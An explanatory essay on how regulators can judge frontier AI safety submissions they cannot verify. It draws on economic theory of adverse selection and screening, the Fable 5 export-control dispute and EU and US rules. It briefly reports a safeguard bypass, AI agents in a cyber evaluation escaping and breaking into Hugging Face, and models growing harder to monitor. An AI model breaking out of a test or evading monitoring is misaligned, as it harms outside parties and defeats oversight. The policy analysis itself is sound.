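# How regulators can judge AI safety submissions they cannot verify

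## What developers submit and what a regulator cannot check

Companies that build the most capable AI models now give governments a good deal of safety material, from test results to emergency plans. Officials must use this material to decide whether a model may go on sale or stay on sale, and they nearly always know less about the model than the company does. Economists call this problem asymmetric information, where one party knows the quality of what is on offer and the other has to act without knowing it. Much of the theory predates modern AI and comes from studies of used cars, insurance and credit.

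A *submission* is the claims, evidence and plan that a developer gives a regulator for approval. It is *sound* if approving it would do more good than harm, and *unsound* if approving it would do more harm than good. Soundness depends on these consequences, not on how polished the document is. Where the law has no licensing step, an official who reads the submission and takes no action against the product has in practice approved it.

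### The case of Fable 5

By June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Mythos 5, which was released to fewer customers, used the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop people from using it for tasks such as breaking into software, so the case for keeping it on the market depended heavily on those safeguards.

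In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It said the safeguards held up substantially better than those of any earlier model on the market, and that no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. It added that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present.

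The US government was not persuaded, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already public and that rival models could find without any workaround. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

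An official in this position has to weigh a list of reassuring claims against one demonstrated bypass. Anthropic's customers lost almost three weeks of access because of the order, for little benefit if the safeguards were as good as the company claimed. But if the bypass was the first sign of a broader problem, the model should not have been on the market. The public record, most of which comes from Anthropic, does not settle which was the case.

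### The documents and the claims in them

Developers submit four main kinds of document. A *safety framework* covers the whole company and describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. A *system card* reports a single model's test results and safeguards. A *risk report* gives the developer's estimate of how much danger its models pose, including those it uses only in-house. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

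Legislators have begun to write versions of these into law, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the texts. California and New York both require large frontier developers (those training the most capable models) to publish a framework, issue a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model, and send officials a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks for a high-level framework and a more detailed Model Report on each model that goes on the market. The provider must revisit its safety justification for a model when it has reasonable grounds to think that events have undermined that justification, which brings the European documents closest to a safety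 case.

How well a regulator can verify a claim depends more on the kind of claim than on the kind of document it appears in. Some claims describe what a model can do, such as whether it can find unknown flaws in a web browser. Others describe what the safeguards stop. A third kind describes what the company has done or promises to do, for example that testers spent thousands of hours on the model or that staff will watch for misuse after release. The developer also concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is partly a value judgement about harms that will mostly fall on other people. The hours of testing are the easiest item on Anthropic's list to check, because there are logs. But they are weak evidence that the risk is acceptable, because testers who do not know where to look can search for a long time and still find nothing.

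### Three obstacles to verification

Sometimes the information exists but the regulator has no right to see it. The California and New York statutes, for example, call for quarterly summaries but not the underlying evaluation data, methods or raw incident logs. Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either statute for checking whether a summary matches what happens inside the company. A competent examiner with the logs could quickly settle many questions about a summary's accuracy, but without them has to rely on the company's description.

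**Expertise.** A regulator may hold the full evidence but lack people who can interpret it. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. This is an opinion piece and its first claim is hard to measure, but there is little doubt that expertise is concentrated in the private sector. In a case like the Fable 5 dispute, an official judging whether a bypass that exposes a few minor flaws is trivial or alarming needs someone who knows what other models can already do and how far the technique might extend. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the European Commission has tried to fill this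 gap with a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford.

A regulator cannot check some claims because nobody, including the developer, has a reliable test for them. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) makes this problem central to its case against government approval. Lyons argues that a drug has fixed chemistry and measurable risks, whereas a language model's behaviour emerges from billions of parameters and an almost endless range of inputs. Models still invent facts after years of work by developers with full access to them. Lyons doubts that a government programme could certify a model as safe if those developers cannot predict or remove such failures.

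Aviation authorities can certify engines that occasionally fail because they have good estimates of how often. Regulators have no trustworthy estimate for rare and severe AI failures, and the claim that no tester has found a universal jailbreak shows why. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak were an independent draw with the same probability *p* of success. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Three thousand failed attempts would then support 95 percent confidence that fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But real attackers are not a random sample of testers. They learn from each other's failures, they have years to try, and anyone who succeeds can publish the method. The formula's assumptions therefore don't hold for the attacks that concern the regulator, and more hours of the same testing would not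 change that.

Monitoring methods can also become less effective over time. In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

The three obstacles call for different remedies. A legislature can grant access by statute and buy expertise, slowly and at market salaries, but it cannot legislate a method that does not exist. Anthropic lists the US government among Fable 5's testers, so lack of access is unlikely to explain all of that dispute. A regulator usually faces some mixture of the three obstacles, but the economic theory starts from the extreme case of an *uninformed regulator*, who sees that a submission has arrived but cannot assess whether it is sound.

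### Concepts from economics

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* gives the classic account of the problem, with used cars as the example. Suppose their quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so if everybody could see quality, every car would be sold and both sides would gain.

Now suppose that only owners know the quality. At a price *p* (no higher than 2), the owners willing to sell are those whose cars are worth *p* or less to them. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, and an average car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. At a price of 1, for example, only cars with quality between 0 and 1 are offered, their average quality is 0.5, and buyers will pay no more than 0.75. If the price falls to 0.75, owners whose cars are worth more than that to them withdraw,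 and the average drops again. No positive price sustains trade, so the market disappears even though every trade would have benefited both parties. *Adverse selection* is this worsening of a pool when the party who decides cannot tell its good members from its bad ones.

A regulator isn't buying anything, so the used-car argument has to be adapted. Sound submissions tend to cost more to produce because they require longer testing, a narrower release and perhaps holding back a profitable feature. If officials treat every submission alike, the careful developer bears those costs and gets the same answer as the careless one. Some careful developers will then spend less or stay away from a voluntary process, and the average quality of submissions will fall. It is unclear how strong this effect is in AI. Frontier developers are few and famous, and they return with a new model every few months,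 unlike someone selling one old car. Lyons relies on roughly this point when he argues that reputation and commercial interest lead companies to police themselves.

*Moral hazard* occurs when a party takes less care because nobody else can observe its effort. Unlike adverse selection, which affects what a submission is worth when it arrives, moral hazard affects how the developer behaves, especially after approval. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains on its own data and connects to new tools every day through February. By March the system may be considerably more capable. If the company decides which changes count as material, and judges each small change immaterial, it never has to file an update between the quarterly reports.

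*Screening* is any procedure the less informed party uses to try to separate sound submissions from unsound ones. It need not involve inspection. For example, an insurer that cannot observe how people drive can offer a cheap policy with a large deductible and an expensive one with none, and careful drivers will tend to pick the first.

Much screening works only with *commitment*, the regulator's ability to fix its decision rule in advance and keep to it. A developer will not spend a year on a demanding test if officials may ignore the result. The Fable 5 order is an example of missing commitment. The letter gave no reasons, so the developer could not tell from it what evidence would have been enough.

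In any such decision, a regulator can approve an unsound submission (a *false approval*) or refuse a sound one (a *false rejection*). If Fable 5's safeguards were adequate, the June order was a false rejection; if not, the weeks of testing before launch had ended in a false approval. Unless the regulator gains information, a stricter rule mostly reduces false approvals by increasing false rejections.

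### Who may refuse what in December 2026

The European Commission has the broadest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, and the fines run up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission can therefore refuse a model, but it does not license them. Providers can release a general-purpose model without its permission, and it has to build a case to stop one.

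So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Its first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluations of models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Signing the Code of Practice is optional. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories,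 while Meta did not sign. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers say about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is a disclosure statute. It requires developers to publish information and to notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects certain employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely, with a 72-hour deadline for most incidents and a requirement that large developers register. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a Mondaq notice of April 2026, gives the Act's effective date as 1 January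 2027. Neither state has officials approve or refuse releases.

The White House came closer to creating one and then backed away. In early May 2026 The New York Times reported that the administration was considering having intelligence and cyber officials lead a federal review of new models before release. Anthropic had alarmed officials in April by announcing that it would limit the release of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. An early, unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later version gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) recounts that Trump called off the signing in May over worries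 about innovation and competition with China, and that the order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes participation voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but the White House had not published it as of 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

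On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls, internal review teams, external auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board. The accord carries no penalties and names no supervising agency, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break a promise made so publicly, but finds the document unclear about when and on what grounds the government may step in. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

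The remaining power is export control, which Washington used against Fable 5 in June. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Congress did not write export-control law to judge safety submissions, and the law gives developers little guidance on what a sound submission would contain, but the order took the model off the market within hours.

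| Regime | What officials receive | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, Model Reports, answers to formal requests | Yes: they can restrict a model or order changes, but they issue no licence before release |
| California SB 53 | Public framework and reports, confidential risk summaries, incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus registration | No |
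| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No filing duty; companies hire their own auditors | No |
| US export controls | Whatever officials already know | Yes, on national-security grounds |

### Systems that never reach the market

Every regime in the table works better for products than for systems that a company keeps to itself. Kwon and Casper examine internal deployment, in which an AI system does real work, such as writing code or running experiments, only within the organisation that built it. Such systems often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public versions. Outsiders also see no evidence of how these systems behave, because there are no customers to complain about them and no independent researchers to test them.

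A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure, then judges compliance. Kwon and Casper's main finding on this point is that this order fails for internal systems, because the regulator needs jurisdiction to compel disclosure of the facts that would establish it. Those facts include how much computing power went into training, what the system can do and whether the company has put it to use. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has this problem. It would let officials demand code, training data and a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and it would prohibit the release of a model whose developer had not complied. But officials could send a demand only to a company they knew to be covered, and the prohibition would apply only once a system left the company's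 hands. On Kwon and Casper's reading, a developer could break the law undetected for years unless an employee spoke up.

Existing laws close parts of the gap. Officials will be able to use New York's register to see which companies to watch, but not which systems those companies run. California has no register. Both states extend some duties to models that a company uses "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers most internal use. However, the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, so for purely internal systems the Commission mainly sees the high-level framework.

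Their analysis interprets legal texts as they stood in January 2026, before any agency had tested them. It probably overstates the difficulty of finding the companies, since officials can guess without a register that OpenAI trains large models. Knowing what those companies run internally is a more serious difficulty. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The following month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents had been taking part in a cyber evaluation. The break-in therefore came from a test that had escaped, and no customer was involved. Uuk reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents there had been.

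## Why screening without information approves nearly everything or nearly nothing

An uninformed regulator cannot tell one submission from another but may still have a rough idea of how often developers' submissions are sound, and that is enough to reach a decision. Suppose that approving a sound submission produces a net benefit *G*, approving an unsound one produces a net loss *L*, and refusing either leaves things as they were, which counts as zero. If a submission is sound with probability *p*, approving it yields *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is zero or more when

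*p* ≥ *L*/(*G* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the *approval threshold*. If approving an unsound submission does three times as much harm as approving a sound one does good, then *G* = 1 and *L* = 3, and the threshold is 3/4. The regulator should then approve any submission that is at least 75 percent likely to be sound. If *L* is 99 instead, the threshold is 99 percent.

Refusal is counted as zero, but the public still loses *G* whenever officials refuse a sound submission. Drug regulation gives a sense of how much harm can follow from approving a dangerous product or delaying a good one. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, report that an epidemiologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to Vioxx, an arthritis drug the agency had approved. They also cite an estimate that the late arrival of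 a single heart drug caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year, though they know of no study that has confirmed it.

For frontier AI, nobody has estimates even this good. Two officials who agree about the evidence can therefore reach opposite decisions. If one puts *L* at three times *G* and the other at nineteen times, their thresholds are 75 and 95 percent, and they will disagree about every submission in between.

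### One decision for the whole pool

A regulator who learns nothing from a submission has to give every submission the same probability of being sound, which is the share of sound ones in the pool, and so makes the same decision on all of them. Suppose there are 100 submissions, and approving a sound one gains *G* = 1 while approving an unsound one loses *L* = 3. If 90 are sound, approving all 100 gains 90 and loses 30, for a total of 60. If 80 are sound, the total is 20. If only 70 are sound, approving everything produces a net loss of 20, so the regulator does better to refuse everything. The ten-point drop from 80 to 70 therefore moves the approval rate from 100 percent to zero.

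Approving some submissions at random doesn't help. Approving half of them yields half of what approving all would, which is 30 instead of 60 in the best of these pools and a loss of 10 in the worst, where approving none would lose nothing. The regulator is indifferent between approving all, some or none only when exactly 75 percent are sound.

Both policies lead to many mistakes even when they are the best available. Approving everything in the 90 percent pool lets through 10 unsound submissions, and refusing everything in the 70 percent pool blocks 70 sound ones. A regulator who could always tell sound submissions from unsound ones would get 90 from the first pool instead of 60, and 70 from the second instead of 0. Information is worth most when the pool is close to the threshold, because there the uninformed regulator gains almost nothing from either policy.

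This derivation assumes that the regulator knows the composition of the pool, wants the best average result, and faces developers who do not react to its decisions. The same split appears in market theory. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (Akkar, 2025) models a seller who offers an asset to one buyer after another at a fixed price *c* between 0 and 1. The asset is worth 1 to a buyer if its quality is high and 0 if it is low, so a buyer gains 1 − *c* or loses *c*. The price corresponds to the approval threshold. When buyers have no information, either the seller almost surely trades regardless of quality, or trade yields no surplus on average.

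A regulator who can investigate can also wait before approving or rejecting. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) start from a solution by the statistician Abraham Wald, in which the decision-maker approves if its belief is above an upper threshold, rejects if it is below a lower one, and pays for more research if it is in between. If research becomes too expensive or too uninformative to be worthwhile, the two thresholds merge into the single threshold derived above.

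### What a weak check changes

Real regulators nearly always learn something. Suppose a check flags half of the unsound submissions and, by mistake, a fifth of the sound ones. In the pool with 90 sound submissions, it flags 18 sound ones and 5 unsound ones. A flagged submission is still 78 percent likely to be sound, so the regulator should approve it anyway, and the check has cost money without changing any decisions. In the pool with 80 sound submissions, it flags 16 sound ones and 10 unsound ones. A flagged submission is then only 62 percent likely to be sound, and the regulator should refuse it.

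| Sound submissions in 100 | Best total without the check | Chance that a flagged submission is sound | Chance that an unflagged submission is sound | Best total with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 (approve all) | 78% | 94% | 60 (approve all) |
| 80 | 20 (approve all) | 62% | 86% | 34 (approve the unflagged) |
| 70 | 0 (refuse all) | 48% | 79% | 11 (approve the unflagged) |
| 60 | 0 (refuse all) | 38% | 71% | 0 (refuse all) |

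In the 90 percent pool, the odds that a submission is sound start at 9 to 1. A flag is 2.5 times as common among unsound submissions as among sound ones, so it lowers the odds to 3.6 to 1. That is still above the 75 percent threshold, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, so the regulator should approve even a flagged submission. A flag would have to be more than three times as common among unsound submissions to change a decision in this pool. By the same arithmetic, this check is useful only when between about 65 and 88 percent of the pool is sound. The regulator should approve every submission in a better pool and refuse every submission in a worse one, whether or not it is flagged.

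Medical devices are a real case with similar numbers. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (2024) proposes a way for the FDA to combine an algorithm with human review when clearing new devices, and counts a device as unsafe if it was later recalled. The FDA has historically refused about 5 percent of applications. The proposed policy would refuse 12.1 percent, 3.4 percent rightly and 8.7 percent wrongly. These figures imply that roughly one device in ten was unsafe, and that 72 percent of the devices the policy refuses would have been safe.

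Whether the FDA should want this policy depends on how the harm from an unsafe device compares with the benefit of a safe one. If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold for clearance is 75 percent, so 72 percent falls just short and the extra refusals are barely worthwhile. If the harm is twice the benefit, the threshold is 67 percent and the FDA should clear those devices. Recalls are a crude measure of harm because some concern minor faults, so the calculation mainly shows that a decent algorithm can improve decisions only slightly when 90 percent of the pool is already good.

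A check can also do damage if officials overrate it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) uses the term "fragile assurance" for methods that provide some information about an AI system but that people routinely treat as more conclusive than they are. Suppose that, in the pool with 60 sound submissions, the regulator believes the check catches 90 percent of unsound submissions when it catches only half. The regulator approves the unflagged group because it expects the group to contain 48 sound submissions and 4 unsound ones. The group actually contains 20 unsound ones, so approving it produces a loss of 12. Without the check, the regulator would have refused everything and lost nothing.

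More checks are not always better either, if a developer needs to pass only one. Suppose developers in the 80 percent pool can go from one examiner to the next until one approves, and each examiner independently runs the check from the table. With one examiner, the total is 34. With two examiners, three quarters of the unsound submissions eventually get through and the total falls to about 32. With three it is about 27, and with many it approaches 20, the total with no check. Akkar proves more generally that, unless some signals can be almost conclusively favourable, adding buyers eventually pushes the surplus from trade down to what it would be with no information.

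### How the pool gets worse

The argument so far has assumed a fixed pool, but developers can see how the regulator behaves and adjust. Uniform treatment gives them no reward for safety work, and for frontier developers the main burden of that work is the time it takes. *What Should Be Done*, a commentary on US policy towards frontier models, points out that developers recoup a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A developer that spends an extra month on testing loses part of that period. A careless rival can spend its extra revenue on staff and computing power for its next model, so the careful developer may fall behind in capability as well as profit.

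Some of the resulting decline occurs because developers with sound systems withdraw, as owners of good cars do in Akerlof's market (hidden quality). The rest occurs because developers do less safety work and submit anyway (hidden effort).

The difference matters because society loses 1 when a developer withdraws a sound submission, but 4 when a developer cuts its safety work and a sound submission becomes unsound, since a benefit of 1 turns into a loss of 3. If the pool again starts with 90 sound submissions and 10 unsound ones, it takes 60 withdrawals of sound submissions to bring it down to the threshold (30 sound out of 40), but only 15 developers cutting their safety work (75 sound out of 100).

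In frontier AI, hidden effort seems a larger worry than hidden quality. A company that has spent heavily on training a model is unlikely to withhold it just because careless rivals also get approval, but it can easily shorten its testing. A better test at submission would reveal hidden quality and reward the effort that went into it. It would do less to encourage the work a developer is supposed to do later, such as watching for misuse.

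*Asymmetric information in the access to pharmaceutical markets* models both problems together. A drug company makes an effort that nobody else can observe, then announces the quality of the resulting drug to an uninformed regulator, to consumers, or to both. Regulating entry tends to be better when companies would otherwise have little incentive to make an effort because the market treats good and bad drugs alike, provided that the measure of welfare does not give too much weight to profits. The case for regulating entry is weaker when companies have other reasons to be careful.

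A gradual decline in safety work can make a regulator switch suddenly from approving everything to refusing everything. Suppose that with each generation of models, five more of the hundred developers cut their safety work. The total benefit from approving everything falls from 60 to 40, then to 20, then to zero. A regulator who follows these changes keeps approving everything until the benefit reaches that zero threshold, then refuses everything in the next generation. Refusing everything gives developers no reason to return to careful work, because the regulator can't tell which ones have done so, and a developer that did would pay for the work and still be refused.

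None of this is inevitable, because careful work also improves a developer's reputation and some safety work makes the product more useful. Selection can even favor the careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses what economists call *advantageous selection*, where the people who buy insurance are sometimes the more cautious ones, who are also better risks. A voluntary review of AI models could attract careful developers in the same way, especially if customers or investors notice who took part. Taking part in a mandatory review doesn't signal that a developer is careful, since everyone has to do it.

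### The conditions for near-universal approval

The derivation needs further conditions to show that an uninformed regulator will approve nearly everything. The simplest is that the pool is good on average. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) starts from this case. If proposals on average benefit the person who must approve them, and the proposal is chosen at random, that person approves it without being able to evaluate it. The result no longer holds when a developer chooses among several plans.

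Carpenter and Ting work out a fuller version. A firm has a product of unknown quality *x*, between 0 and 1. The firm privately holds one of two estimates of *x*, and the regulator knows only what proportion of firms hold the higher one. The firm can run up to two public experiments, each of which succeeds with probability *x*. It pays for each experiment and for submitting, and it may also withdraw. If the regulator approves, the firm receives *x* and the regulator receives *x* − *k*, where *k* is the regulator's standard. Carpenter and Ting set *k* so that a firm with the higher estimate becomes acceptable after one success, while a firm with the lower estimate needs two.

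Suppose the two estimates are 30 and 20 percent, each carrying as much weight as ten earlier trials. One success raises them to 4/11 (36 percent) and 3/11 (27 percent). With a standard of 32 percent, the regulator would like to approve the first product and refuse the second, but it cannot tell which is which. If at least 42 percent of firms hold the better estimate, products with one success in one experiment meet the standard on average, and the regulator approves them all. If fewer do, the regulator either approves some of these submissions at random or approves none until a second experiment, and the average quality of the products it approves often exactly equals the standard. It never approves a product that has had no successes.

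This regulator cannot see what the firm privately believes, but it does see test results, so it has more information than the bare derivation assumes. The experiments also help improve the pool of submissions before it reaches the regulator. In Carpenter and Ting's data on 16,723 drugs with reliable clinical records, companies had submitted only 2,789, or 16.7 percent, to the FDA. They had abandoned the others or left their status unresolved. A high approval rate after that much filtering may indicate that the process works. AI law has no equivalent of these trials, so the same approval rate for AI models would be much weaker evidence that the models were sound.

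A regulator may also approve a poor pool to avoid the losses that come with refusing. If the regulator loses *R* on each refusal, approval is better whenever *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* ≥ −*R*, which lowers the threshold to (*L* − *R*)/(*G* + *L*). With *R* = 0.5, it falls from 75 to 62.5 percent. In the pool with 70 sound submissions, approving everything still loses 20, but refusing everything now loses 50, so the regulator approves. The loss from refusing may come from staff time and lawsuits, or from reviewers' career motives.

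*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that regulators bear the burden of proving non-compliance, which gives AI providers considerable room to evade the rules. In Europe, for example, the Commission has to build a case before it can restrict a model. Some proposals go further and make approval the default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Under such rules the approval rate would be close to 100 percent, whatever the quality of the models submitted. The evaluations might still be useful, for example by warning other agencies, but they would not determine which models reach the market.

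Regulators may not notice when the share of sound submissions falls. Suppose officials still believe that 90 percent are sound when the true figure has dropped to 70. They approve everything and expect a benefit of 60, but society loses 20. In principle experience should correct them, but for frontier AI it would do so slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each releases four models a year, officials make twenty decisions a year. Suppose that one unsound release in ten causes serious and visible harm within the year. If officials approve everything, the chance of a year with no such harm is about 82 percent when 90 percent of submissions are sound, and 54 percent when 70 percent are. Even at the lower figure, they would more likely than not see no such harm that year, and could easily go on believing that 90 percent of submissions are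 sound.

Policymakers who rely on published statistics face a version of this problem. *Risk management in the use of published statistical results for policy decisions* (2023) describes an official who receives a finding with a stated error rate but does not understand how the researchers produced it. In one toy example some researchers commit fraud, and in another some use a poor method because it is convenient. To work out the true error rate, the official would have to know how common such researchers are. Many officials could not do this and would err on the side of caution, discounting honest findings along with the rest. The paper concludes that this would make adverse selection worse.

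Refusals elsewhere can also lower the quality of a pool without anyone noticing. Akkar cites the collapse of the British bank HBOS, which regulators blamed partly on its lending to many borrowers whom better-established banks had turned away. Something similar could happen between countries. Suppose one regulator uses the weak check on the 80 percent pool and refuses the 26 flagged submissions, whose developers then take them to a second country. If officials there don't know about the refusals and assume that 80 percent are sound, they will approve all 26. Only 16 are sound, so the result is a loss of 14. Sharing records of refusals would prevent this mistake with little effort.

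### Cheap entry and near-universal refusal

Universal approval attracts unsound submissions. With 90 sound submissions in the pool, approving everything remains worthwhile until 30 unsound ones join them, when the sound share falls to exactly 75 percent (90 of 120). If approval is certain and worth more than the cost of filing, submitters have no reason to stop at 30 unsound submissions. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that when bluffing is profitable, as when a drug company gains from submitting a drug that does not work, low-value activity may overrun the regulator.

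A regulator who knows the composition of the pool will then stop approving everything. But if it refused everything, developers would have no reason to file unsound submissions, and it would want to approve any sound ones that still arrived. The result can be a lottery, in which the regulator approves some submissions at random. Suppose filing costs $1 million, and approval is worth $10 million to an unsound developer and somewhat more to a sound one, whose product will last longer. Unsound developers enter if the regulator approves more than 10 percent of submissions and leave if it approves fewer. The pool settles at 90 sound and 30 unsound submissions, with an approval rate of 10 percent. On average, 9 of the 12 approved submissions are sound and 3 are unsound, and the harm from the 3 cancels the benefit from the 9.

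If filing cost half as much, the approval rate would fall to 5 percent. A low filing cost therefore harms sound developers mainly by making the regulator suspicious of everyone. Carpenter and Ting find the same relationship when a firm submits after one success and one later failure and the regulator randomizes between approval and refusal. In that case, the chance of approval equals the cost of submitting divided by what approval is worth to the firm with the worse estimate. A higher submission cost makes submissions more credible, so the regulator approves more of them, and false approvals rise too.

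Training a frontier AI model is very expensive, which limits how many companies can build one and therefore how many submissions a regulator receives. But a developer has already spent that money by the time it files, and filing costs little compared with the value of a release. The expense of training therefore does little to discourage a developer from submitting a system it suspects is unsound.

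A regulator can also end up refusing nearly everything when it deals with only a few large firms. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models fields in which the firm has most of the knowledge about a policy's consequences and officials find it very hard to build their own expertise. In *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Callander and Li (2024) study what such a regulator can learn from competing firms. Several firms know how good a new technology is, and each recommends whichever decision would earn it the most. New entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves, so the regulator learns little from their support. The established firm is more credible because it also profits from the status quo, but it recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market.

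With more competitors, the established firm is less likely to win, so the regulator hears credible support less often. For a regulator concerned mainly with avoiding harm, the probability of approval falls towards zero as competition grows, even though competition raises the expected benefit of the technology. Callander and Li name advanced AI and nuclear power among the technologies they have in mind. Their model assumes that firms cannot back their claims with hard evidence and that mistakes are difficult to reverse. It fits forecasts about the long-run effects of AI better than questions officials can test, such as whether a given safeguard stops a known attack.

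These calculations all assume the regulator knows the probability that a submission is sound. For a new kind of AI system, there may be no defensible figure, and officials also know that others will judge them in hindsight. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, studies a regulator in this position who tries to minimise the largest regret it could later face. This regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming.

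With the numbers used above, a regulator that allows a fraction *a* of full release has a regret of 1 − *a* if the system proves sound and 3*a* if it proves unsound. The larger of the two is smallest at *a* = 1/4, where both equal 0.75, compared with a maximum regret of 1 for refusing outright and 3 for approving outright. This result assumes that harm grows in proportion to the release. If one customer with access could do most of the damage, releasing the system to a quarter of the customers would avoid much less than three quarters of the expected harm.

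## When developers choose which plan to submit

A developer can usually release a new model in more than one way. It can offer the model to everyone with strong safeguards, or to a smaller set of customers with some of those safeguards removed, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It can release early and monitor closely, or test for longer and release later. Officials see only the plan the developer submits, and they know much less than the developer about the alternatives.

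An uninformed regulator therefore has to ask why the developer picked this plan, because the plans developers choose to submit can be bad on average even when the available plans are good on average. Ali and colleagues model this problem for proposals in general. Their examples include regulators assessing projects with details that are hard to evaluate, legislatures voting on bills drafted behind closed doors, and chief executives weighing their managers' investment ideas. They do not discuss AI, but their proposer and responder correspond closely to a developer and a regulator.

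### One plan out of several

In the main example, each workable plan has a characteristic *x*. Approving the plan is worth *x* to the developer and 2 − *x* to the regulator, so a larger *x* helps the developer at the regulator's expense. Refusing it is worth zero to both. A plan is sound from the public's point of view if *x* is below 2.

The values of *x* are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small values are more common than large ones. The chance that a draw exceeds *t* is e^(−*t*), so about 86 percent of plans are sound and 14 percent benefit only the developer. A plan picked at random is worth 1 to each side on average.

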